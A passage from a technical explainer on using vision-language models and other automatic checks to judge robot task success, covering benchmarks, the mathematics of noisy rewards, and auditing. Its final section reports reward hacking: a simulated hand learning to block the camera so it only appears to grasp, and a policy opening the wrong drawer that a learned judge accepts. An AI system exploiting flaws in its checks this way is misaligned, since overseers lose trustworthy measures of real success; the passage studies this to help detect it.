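Two projects from September 2026 try to reduce the human work. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) introduces PARTS, which rewards individual stages of a long task and concentrates practice on the stages where the robot often fails. In a hypothetical task with four stages that each succeed 95% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time, the robot would complete the whole task in 0.95⁴ × 0.40, or about 33%, of its attempts. Raising the weak stage to 75% would bring this to about 61%. If that stage has its own reward, the robot also receives it for completing the stage even when it fails later in the task.

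PARTS raised full-task success from 32% to 61% on a two-armed robot and from 50% to 95% on a single arm, with tens of minutes of practice per task on average. It still needed some human involvement, though less than the methods it was compared with. Because it rewards stages separately, someone or something also has to judge each practised stage.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes FIND, a system that practises, evaluates its own attempts and trains in a continuous loop. In a workspace with eight tasks, it raised the success rate from 55% to 71.9%. People still provided demonstrations for the training and assessed the success rate independently of FIND's own evaluation. Independent assessment by people is worth keeping even if a robot can otherwise practise alone, and it takes little time. If an automatic judge wrongly accepts about 5% of failures, people can measure that rate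 to within two percentage points by checking around 460 failed attempts, which takes less than an hour and a half at 10 seconds each.

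## Models that judge success from video

People can label only a small share of a large fleet's attempts, so something else has to score the rest. The main candidate is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text. It needs only the robot's cameras and a written instruction, so one model can in principle judge thousands of tasks. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents an open judge that takes about a quarter of a second per episode on one high-end graphics processor. That comes to $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, before the cost of preparing the videos and serving the model. Human labels cost about $83 per 1,000 at the wage and speed assumed in the previous section.

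### From frames to a reward

RoboJev shows how a video becomes a number:

1. A program picks ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera.
2. It passes these images to the model in order, along with the instruction and the question of whether the robot had completed it by the end.
3. A language model chooses its next word by giving every candidate a score. The program reads only the scores for "true" and "false".
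4. The program turns the two scores into a probability.

Apart from a fixed offset for each word, the formula is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score for "true" − score for "false") / T))

T is a constant that Chen set to 0.9, using labelled episodes, so that the probabilities would match how often robots succeeded. If "true" scores 1.8 points more than "false", the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.8/0.9)), or about 88%. A training program could use that probability as the reward, or give a reward of 1 whenever it exceeds a cutoff such as 50%.

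Models that judge success from video produce different kinds of output. RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues trained, scores the end of an episode from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means the robot met every requirement. Some models estimate progress from 0 to 1 at every frame, which gives a dense reward. Others only identify which of two moments or attempts is closer to the goal, so a program has to convert these comparisons into a reward.

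### Four ways to make a judge

The easiest method is zero-shot prompting, which means asking an existing model for a score without training it on robot videos. Lee and colleagues used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 this way. The weakness of this method is that language models are often bad at giving numerical scores, even when they have recognised what happened.

*TOPReward* avoids the written number. Its prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model would answer "True":

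reward = log(probability of "True", given the video so far and the instruction)

A probability of 50% gives a log probability of −0.69, and 1% gives −4.6. Over 150 successful episodes, the average was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, so the model was responding to the instruction as well as to the sight of a robot finishing a movement. The method requires no training, but putting the prompt in the usual chat format can make the results much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which enforces that format, did better when it wrote its estimates as numbers. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that zero-shot scores are not calibrated rewards and often need rescaling or a cutoff before anyone can train on them.

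A team can also train the model on labelled episodes. Public robot recordings are mostly successes, so Lee and colleagues manufactured failures from them. They kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to cleaning the pot, or they cut the video off before the robot had finished. Adding these examples to the training data reduced the average error of the smaller of their two models from 1.45 to 0.85 points on the five-point scale. However, they made almost no difference on the 1,000 test recordings of real policies succeeding and failing (0.80 without them and 0.81 with them). The rest of the test consisted of successful demonstrations and failures manufactured in the same way, so the improvement may not carry over to real mistakes.

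In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) staged physical failures in a simulator. They switched off collision avoidance so the arm hit things, shifted the grasp so the fingers missed the object, and twisted the gripper while it carried the object so the object fell.

The remaining approach is to train on comparisons. If a robot carries a cup most of the way to a shelf and drops it, nobody can say exactly how much progress it made, but a successful attempt is clearly better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, used this to learn from failures that had no progress labels. Their collection has over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The training minimises the sum of three errors:

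total error = error in comparisons + error in progress + error in success

Each comparison pairs a success with a failure at the same task, a video of the right task with one of the wrong task, or a normal video with one that partly runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. After training, the model can score a single video. Liang and colleagues tested how well its scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for a random order. Training on progress alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

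### What the two common scores mean

Mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's score and the correct one. Suppose two judges score four attempts at the drawer:

| Attempt | Correct score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer fully open | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Drawer half open | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Drawer open a crack | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gripper missed the handle | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Judge A and Judge B both have a mean absolute error of 1, but Judge A is much better for training. If a score of 4 or more earns a reward, Judge A rewards only the real success, while Judge B also rewards a complete failure.

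A mean error is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate progress in tenths and cut its mean error from 0.378 to 0.302. If all eleven possible labels were equally common, answering 0.5 every time would give a lower error, about 0.27. Part of the problem is that their labels recorded how much of the video had passed, and robots rarely progress at a steady rate. The estimates still improved policies in simulation, so a poor mean error doesn't rule out a useful reward.

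The other common score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Suppose a judge gives three successes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three failures 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The success scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a cutoff of 0.5, the judge accepts one failure (a false positive) and rejects one success (a false negative). Raising the cutoff to 0.7 removes the false positive, and lowering it to 0.35 removes the false negative, but no cutoff removes both.

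AUROC gives a rough idea of the error rates to expect. If the scores of successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width, and the cutoff lies halfway between them, the false positive and false negative rates are both about 19% for an AUROC of 0.89, 10% for 0.965 and 4% for 0.993.

### Benchmark results in 2026

Lee and colleagues released the main public test, RoboRewardBench, in January 2026. It has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, each with a human-checked score from 1 to 5. RoboReward 8B had the lowest mean error of the 22 models compared, at 0.665 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came eleventh at 0.906, although Google had trained it for this kind of judgment. A model that always answered 3 would have a mean error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

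GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because the same model helped write the altered instructions and screen their labels. On the 1,000 recordings of real policies, which people scored, its error was 0.862, slightly worse than the 0.847 of a small open model with no reward training. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5's error was 0.811, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had errors of 0.901 and 0.887.

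Several teams have since published tests of their own:

| Test | Episodes | Measure | The team's own model | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, January 2026 | 2,831 | Mean error, scale of 1 to 5 | 0.665 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5: 0.906 |
| *TOPReward*, February 2026 | 279 | AUROC | 0.965 | Robometer: 0.930 |
| Liang and colleagues, July 2026 | 976 | Kendall's tau | 0.64 | RoboReward 4B: 0.50; TOPReward: 0.13 |
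| Fang and colleagues, July 2026 | Held-out part of 27,000 | Mean error, scale of 0 to 1 | 0.081 | RoboReward 8B: 0.230; Robometer: 0.366 |
| Chen, October 2026 | 459 | AUROC | 0.890 | The model before robot training: 0.900 |

In every row but the last, the team's own model wins. Robometer beats TOPReward easily in one test and loses to it in another. The tests use different robots and measures, and teams tend to develop their models on data that resemble their own tests. The same model can also get different scores on the same benchmark. *Robo2Process* (June 2026) reports an error of 0.996 for RoboReward 8B on the recordings of real policies, where Lee and colleagues had reported 0.768. The two teams may have prepared the videos or the prompt differently.

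RoboJev was clearly less accurate on unfamiliar robots. On 268 new recordings from a type of robot in its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.993, and its two error rates averaged 4.8%. On the 459 recordings from laboratories and robots outside that data, its AUROC was 0.890, and its error rates averaged 21.8%. The extra training on robot videos helped only with the familiar type of robot.

Chen also tested some of the latest general models. On 135 clear clips from public collections, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 127 correctly, RoboJev 126, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol 125 each. On 80 recordings of two tasks that RoboJev had not trained on, both GPT models averaged 3.7% error, against 7.5% for RoboJev, although they saw only four frames instead of ten or more. So general models without robot training can match a specialised judge when the video is clear. But on the unfamiliar robots, GPT-6 Astra's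 AUROC was only about 0.86, and four frames may have been too few there.

### Training robots on a model's verdicts

Lee and colleagues used a real robot to measure how much a policy loses when a model replaces the person giving the reward, which a benchmark can't show. On the drawer task, RoboReward 8B's rewards produced about 88% of the improvement that human rewards did. On the toy monkey task, they produced about 64% of the improvement, raising the success rate to 50%, compared with 75% for human rewards.

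Across the two tasks, policies trained with the human reward succeeded in 33 of 40 tests, compared with 26 for RoboReward and 11 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Luck could explain the gap between the human reward and RoboReward, but not the gap between the human reward and Gemini. The two models also ranked in the same order on the benchmark. In a separate simulated experiment with three tasks, the accuracy of a reward model and the success of the policy trained on it had a correlation of 0.83. So benchmark scores help predict training results, at least for short tasks like these.

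Liang and colleagues later trained a different robot to put a bowl on a table. In about 45 minutes, Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward 4B's raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which also ended the episode too early. Robometer detected when the robot had finished, and people only reset the scene. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward's brought no improvement. The researchers didn't compare either model with rewards given by a person, so the results don't show how close Robometer comes to human judgment.

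Schroeder, Weng and colleagues set a harder test in *SOLE-R1* (March 2026). Their robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations, so the model's progress estimates were their only guidance. A robot that starts this way gets into many situations absent from the model's training data, and intensive training tends to lead it to the ones that the model scores too highly. At each step, SOLE-R1 writes a short explanation of what has changed and what remains, then scores progress from −100 to 100. Robots learned 24 of 40 new tasks with it, most of them in simulators, and fewer than 10 with any of the other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Robometer.

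### Misread endings, reworded instructions and recoveries

Some mistakes would be obvious to a person. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an episode that ended with the toy monkey hovering above the towel. As with the closed drawer, its description of the video included a step that hadn't clearly happened, in this case the gripper lowering the toy onto the towel. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence. This is particularly harmful for a success check, because robots often fail just before completing the task.

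The wording of the instruction can also change the verdict. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings and 21,673 rewordings of their instructions, and used three language models to remove any that changed the meaning. In one example, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" took the same video from a score of 1 to a score of 5. The table shows how often a recording got a failing score (1 or 2) with one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) with another, as of September 2026:

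| Model | Synonyms | Different sentence structure | Goal described instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |

Each recording had about nine rewordings, giving many chances for a contradiction. A single rewording changed GPT-5.1's verdict in 4% to 10% of cases and RoboReward 8B's in 1% to 4%. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were consistently steadier. A team that uses one wording throughout training will avoid contradictory rewards but may pick a bad wording, so it would be sensible to try several on labelled episodes first.

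Recovery from a mistake is a problem mainly for models that score progress. Many learn from demonstrations in which progress rises steadily. If a robot drops a bottle and picks it up again, its progress should fall and then rise, and the scene may look the same as it did earlier. For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,156 successful episodes of handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, 263 of which included a mistake and a recovery.

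Wang and colleagues' model gives a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. It might assign equal probability to 30% and 70% progress if it can't determine whether the robot has already scanned the bottle. The average, 50%, would match neither possibility, and the median could jump between them from one frame to the next. The model therefore outputs the likely level closest to its previous estimate. On 120 bottle episodes, 25 of them with mistakes, the mean error was 3.3% of the scale with this method and 6.0% with the median. On 196 parcel episodes, only one of which had a mistake, the error was about 1.1% with either method. But they trained a separate model for each task, using stages and mistakes marked by people, so this is not yet a general-purpose judge. Checking only the final result largely avoids the ambiguity about how far the robot has progressed.

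### What a camera cannot see

Better models should reduce all of these errors, but they can't recover information that the video doesn't contain. An ordinary camera doesn't measure force, tightness, weight or heat, so a loose screw can look the same as a tight one, and a hot pan the same as a cold one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may miss failures that depend on contact force or an unstable grasp until something visibly goes wrong.

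When some failures look the same as successes on video, a model that judges from video alone can't avoid errors. Suppose a robot drives 100 screws. It tightens 60 properly, leaves 15 loose but flush with the surface, and leaves 25 sticking out. A model that detects everything visible in the video will accept the 60 tight screws and the 15 loose, flush ones. It therefore accepts 15 of the 40 failures, a false positive rate of 37.5%. It could reject those 15 only by also rejecting tight screws that look the same. A torque reading from the screwdriver would easily distinguish the loose screws from the tight ones, and a program can combine that reading with the model's output.

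Sampling frames can also hide brief events. Ten evenly spaced frames from a 30-second video are more than three seconds apart, so a cup could tip and right itself between two of them. RoboJev's AUROC on unfamiliar robots fell from 0.890 to 0.776 when the model had only the final image. More frames would help with visible events that are brief, and another camera would help with events hidden behind the arm.

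Even people often can't tell from a video whether a robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 clips from public robot collections, who found 65 too ambiguous to judge. The 93% to 94% accuracy figures for those collections exclude these clips. If people can't agree on whether sample recordings of a new task show success, the task probably needs a better camera view or another sensor before a better model.

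## How much random measurement error training can tolerate

Every success check described so far makes some mistakes. The easiest to analyse are random errors, where all failures are equally likely to pass the check and all successes are equally likely to fail it, whatever the robot did. These errors mostly slow training down, unlike errors that a policy can learn to seek out. They become a serious problem at high reliability, when a team needs to know whether a policy succeeds 99% or 99.9% of the time.

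### Youden's index

Youden's index combines a check's two error rates into one number. It is the true positive rate (TPR), which is 1 minus the false negative rate, less the false positive rate (FPR):

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect check has a J of 1, while a coin toss or a check that rejects everything has a J of 0. If J is below 0, the check accepts a larger share of failures than of successes, and a team that noticed this could swap the verdicts. Unlike accuracy, J doesn't depend on how often the robot succeeds. The automatic grasp check that Nakahara and colleagues audited had a J of about 0.85. Chen's video judge had a J of about 0.90 on a familiar type of robot and 0.56 on unfamiliar ones. Inspecting hospital surfaces by eye had a J of 0.12.

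If a policy truly succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the check accepts a share q:

q = TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s) = FPR + J × s

For the untrained drawer policy, with a success rate of 10% and a check that errs 10% each way, this gives 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.18, which matches the 18 rewards in 100 attempts counted earlier. Anyone who knows the error rates can work backwards:

s = (q − FPR) / J = (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 0.10

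So a noisy check can still give an unbiased estimate of the success rate, but the estimate is less precise because dividing by J also magnifies the random variation in q.

### Does noise change where training ends up?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a noisy reward only slows learning or can also change its outcome. They analysed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm widely used to train language models. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and scores each one against the group:

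advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Let p be the share of bad attempts, so that p = 1 − s. In the simplest version of the analysis, where attempts are either good or bad, p changes at this rate:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

η (eta) is the learning rate, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards, √(q(1 − q)). A good attempt earns J more reward than a bad one on average, and GRPO divides this difference by σ. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the algorithm needs both good and bad attempts to compare. The other appears because a given update barely changes a policy that already chooses the same action almost every time.

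Apart from J, everything multiplied together after the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, the share of bad attempts shrinks towards zero.
- If J is 0, the policy drifts without any systematic improvement.
- If J is below 0, bad attempts take over.

The equation also shows why a policy that never succeeds can't begin to improve. Its p is 1, so the factor (1 − p)² is zero and p stays at 1, however good the check is. False positives don't help, because all failures are equally likely to be rewarded by mistake.

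Rad and colleagues summarise the case of J above 0 as "rate, not fate", and suggest that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. This rule of thumb leaves out σ, which also changes with the noise. For a check that errs 10% each way, J is 0.8, so by this rule training would take 1.25 times as much as with a perfect check. Solving the full equation gives a larger increase, especially when the policy is already good: about 1.4 times as much training to go from 10% to 90% success, and about 2.7 times as much to go from 90% to 99%.

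The equation also helps explain why false positives slow learning more when successes are rare, and false negatives slow it more when failures are rare. A check that rejects 70% of successes but never accepts a failure has a J of 0.3, as does one that accepts 70% of failures but never rejects a success. When the policy succeeds 13% of the time, learning is about 2.3 times as fast with the first check as with the second. At 99% success, it is about eight times as fast with the second.

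### The experiments on code

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They ran unit tests on each program and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each model trained for 1,410 steps on about 10,000 problems, with eight attempts per problem. The researchers repeated each condition five times and tested the trained models on 594 other problems. The untrained model solved 12.8% of those problems at the first attempt.

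| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted it would. At a J of 0.3, the check with only false negatives did better, as the equation predicts for a model that rarely succeeds, but the gap was only about eight problems out of 594. The experiment doesn't establish the "not fate" half of the claim, because training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs were still well behind the clean one. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the runs would have ended.

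The theory assumes that errors are random, training steps are small, groups are large enough for averages to be meaningful, and there is no penalty for moving away from the original policy. A robot project may not meet these conditions. Many teams add such a penalty to keep training stable, and Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at an intermediate success rate that depends on J, so noise does lower the final result. HIL-SERL and Recap, two of the real-robot systems described earlier, don't use GRPO, so the equation doesn't predict how fast they would learn. The sign of J probably still matters for them, since a policy can't learn to succeed from a reward that has no relation to success.

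### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows how often its check errs, it can adjust the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) derived a substitute reward whose average equals the true reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted the idea to language models. Their backward correction is the formula for recovering s, applied to a single attempt:

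corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With errors of 10% each way, an accepted attempt gets 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. Real successes then average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and real failures average 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. Individual verdicts are still wrong as often as before. When J is small, the correction also makes training unstable because the two possible rewards are far apart (five points at a J of 0.2).

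Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It multiplies each attempt's contribution to the update by a weight:

weight if accepted = FNR

weight if rejected = FNR − 1

With a false negative rate of 10%, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. They average zero over real successes and −J over real failures, so the policy learns by moving away from failures. To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues sent a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker. A robot team could do the same by having a person check one in ten rejected episodes.

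GRPO cancels the correction for measurement error if the program applies it before normalizing the rewards. GRPO normalizes by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, so corrected rewards of 1.125 and −0.125 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues avoid this by applying the correction after normalization.

### What other studies of language models found

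*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for language models. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, and that random errors mostly slow learning. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% even though researchers had flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. With no rewards flipped, it rose to 76%.

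Other results in the review are less encouraging. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In a study with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the original policy, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Corrections worked best on artificial noise. With real checkers, the methods of Cai and colleagues added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

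As Gupta and Joshi point out, two 2026 papers with seemingly contradictory titles studied different kinds of noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped verdicts at random and found that noise mainly affects the speed of learning. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found lasting damage from wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes, which rewarded the same wrong answer every time. The forward correction failed on these keys even when it used the true noise rates. For a robot, the nearest equivalent would be a drawer sensor with a misplaced zero point.

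The review also warns against reading too much into a successful training run. One Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained 21.4 points on a test after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. A robot team can guard against misreading its own results by training one policy on random rewards for comparison. All this evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen, mostly on mathematics.

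### Tests on robots

No published experiment seems to have varied J on a real robot as systematically as Rad and colleagues did on code, but there are partial tests in simulation. *PAVE* (2026) describes a method that trains a robot policy partly on its own attempts, which a learned critic labels. The researchers flipped some of these labels at random:

| Labels flipped | Success on LIBERO-Plus | Success on RT Random |
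|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% | 82.7% | 41.1% |

Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered performance by only about four points on each benchmark. However, the policy also learned from demonstrations and human corrections, which the researchers did not alter and which probably reduced the effect. They say the test doesn't guarantee robustness, because systematic errors on rare situations, such as recoveries from mistakes, are a different risk.

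*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) similarly finds that a success detector is still useful at a moderate error rate but not at a high one. That detector determined when a robot should move on to its next sub-task, so the result provides little evidence about how much error training can tolerate.

The closest test to the theory is in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025). The researchers trained policies with GRPO-style updates on simulated table-top tasks, using only a learned model's verdicts as the reward, while the simulator recorded the truth. They compared three runs:

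| Run | True positive rate | False positive rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, 200 updates | About 98% | Rose to about 35% | Rose steadily |
| Long run, 500 updates | About 98% for most of the improvement | Rose from about 8% to 30% | Rose from about 55% to 70% in 300 to 350 updates, then fell |
| Short run, different reward model | 70% to 80% | 10% to 20% | Stayed around 50% |

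In the third run J was about 0.6, close to its value at the end of the first, yet the policy didn't improve. If the errors were random, the equation for GRPO would predict slower learning rather than none. Perhaps 200 updates were too few, or perhaps the model tended to reject the same kinds of success each time. The decline during the long run doesn't fit fixed random errors either, and suggests that the policy had started to find failures that the model accepted. These explanations are tentative because there was only one run per condition, but a J above 0 was not enough to guarantee progress.

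The researchers conclude that a reward model should above all recognise most successes. But *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), a study of simulated agents that follow instructions, concludes that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The two may disagree partly because their policies succeeded at different rates, since false positives matter most when real successes are rare.

Two easy precautions help particularly against random errors. The first is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If a judge errs 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts is wrong only 0.9% of the time. On a task of putting a carrot on a plate, *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* reports that the improvement from training rose from 6.9 points with one verdict per attempt to 13.8 with five. The second is to ignore doubtful verdicts.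 *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes a system that judges each simulated attempt twice, on the original video and on a regenerated one. If the two verdicts disagree, the system gives the attempt the average reward of the others in its group of eight, so that it has no influence on the policy. If the verdicts disagree on more than two attempts in a group, the system discards the whole group.

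### Telling 99% from 99.9%

For many commercial tasks, 99% success is too low. A robot that handles 1,000 parcels a day would drop or misplace ten of them. Suppose a team has one policy that succeeds 99% of the time and another that succeeds 99.9% of the time, and wants to detect the difference. The usual standard is a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of episodes needed for each policy is approximately:

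n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₂ − q₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With a perfect check, the observed rates are the true ones:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0010) / 0.009² ≈ 1,050

Now suppose the check errs 5% each way, so J is 0.9. The observed rates are 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 94.1% and 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.999 = 94.91%:

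n = 7.84 × (0.0555 + 0.0483) / 0.0081² ≈ 12,400

The check's mistakes shrink the measured gap between the two policies only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.81 percentage points. But they also cause most of the rejections, which makes the variance almost ten times as large. At 45 seconds per episode, the average in RL-100, the test would take 155 hours per policy instead of 13.

Most of the apparent failures aren't real either. In 10,000 attempts by the 99% policy:

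real failures that the check rejects = 100 × 0.95 = 95

successes that the check rejects = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

share of rejections that are real failures = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

For the 99.9% policy, only about 2% of rejected episodes are real failures, so an engineer reviewing them for something to fix would mostly be watching successes. Training has the same problem. If GRPO makes eight attempts and the check rejects one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.6 and the other seven get about 0.4 each. At 99% success, about five in six rejections push the policy away from something it did correctly. The average update is still in the right direction, but it is small compared with the noise.

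If a person reviews every rejected episode without mistakes, the false negative rate falls to zero. The false positive rate stays at 5%, but this has little effect because there are so few failures to accept. The observed success rates become 99.05% and 99.905%, and the same formula gives about 1,110 episodes per policy, almost as few as with a perfect check. The person would review about 120 episodes across both policies, which takes 20 minutes at 10 seconds each.

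Correcting the success rate with a formula is less useful at this level, because it needs very accurate error rates. If the team believes the true positive rate is 95% and it is really 96%, they will calculate a success rate of 99% from an observed rate of 94.1%, when the true success rate is 97.9%. That mistake is larger than the difference the team wants to measure. Comparing two policies with the same check largely avoids the problem, as long as the check's error rates are the same for both.

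### How to audit a check

An audit compares a check's results with careful human labels or a physical test. It should report the number of cases behind each error rate, because small samples give imprecise estimates. NVIDIA illustrates this for success rates with the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates an exact confidence interval for a proportion. If a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 attempts, it narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%.

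*AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system for testing robots automatically, accepted a success classifier if its accuracy was above 95% on roughly 100 held-out images. A classifier that got 96 of 100 right could have a true accuracy between 90% and 99%. The paper's designers also ran the classifiers while a person steered the robot, which was sensible because a fixed set of images may miss situations the robot gets into.

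If an audit finds no errors at all, a simple rule gives an upper limit. Suppose the true error rate is e. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3 / n

A check that rejects all 300 of 300 failures has a false positive rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. One error in n cases raises the limit to about 4.7 / n, and two raise it to about 6.3 / n. Here n is the number of failures when estimating the false positive rate, and the number of successes when estimating the false negative rate. *VLAW* (2026) reports, based on 40 hand-labelled episodes, that accepting an attempt only when a video model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives. Even if all 40 had been failures and the model had rejected every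 one, the false positive rate could have been as high as 7%.

The right size for an audit depends on its purpose. An audit of 20 successes and 20 failures, with one error of each kind, gives a J of 0.90, give or take about 0.14. That is enough to show that J is above 0, but the sample is far too small to show that a check can distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

The cases also need to be independent. Many frames from one episode, or many episodes with the same object in the same place, tend to produce the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics checkers in which errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. By the standard formula, eight such answers carry only as much information as 1.7 independent ones:

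8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

So 100 episodes from 100 different scenes are worth far more than 100 from five.

Finally, the audit should use the policy's own attempts from both the start and the end of training. Wan and colleagues recommend this, as do Gupta and Joshi. If errors are random, both error rates should stay roughly constant, so a rising false positive rate suggests that they aren't random. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, by the same standard as before, takes about 140 failures from each end of training. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time would need about 14,000 attempts to produce 140 failures. A team can get failures faster by making the task harder or by staging them, but staged failures may be easier to recognise than a trained policy's own.

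## How training exploits systematic measurement error

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using a reward based on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, blame the single camera angle. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

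The people in this experiment made a systematic error by accepting one kind of failure much more often than others. When a check overrates one kind of failure, training makes that failure more common. Random errors don't have this effect because all failures earn the same reward on average, so a policy gains nothing by changing how it fails.

### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

The most detailed robot study of this effect is *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026; not the HIL-SERL team). The researchers told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. They classed a failed attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

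The researchers took a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained copies of it for about 5,000 episodes each. The reward came either from Robometer, one of the video judges described earlier, or from the simulator's exact reading of how far the middle drawer had opened. They did five training runs per reward and tested each trained policy 512 times. They then ran three policies per reward on a real arm and cabinet without further training, for 120 trials in each row of the table.

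| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True drawer position | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |

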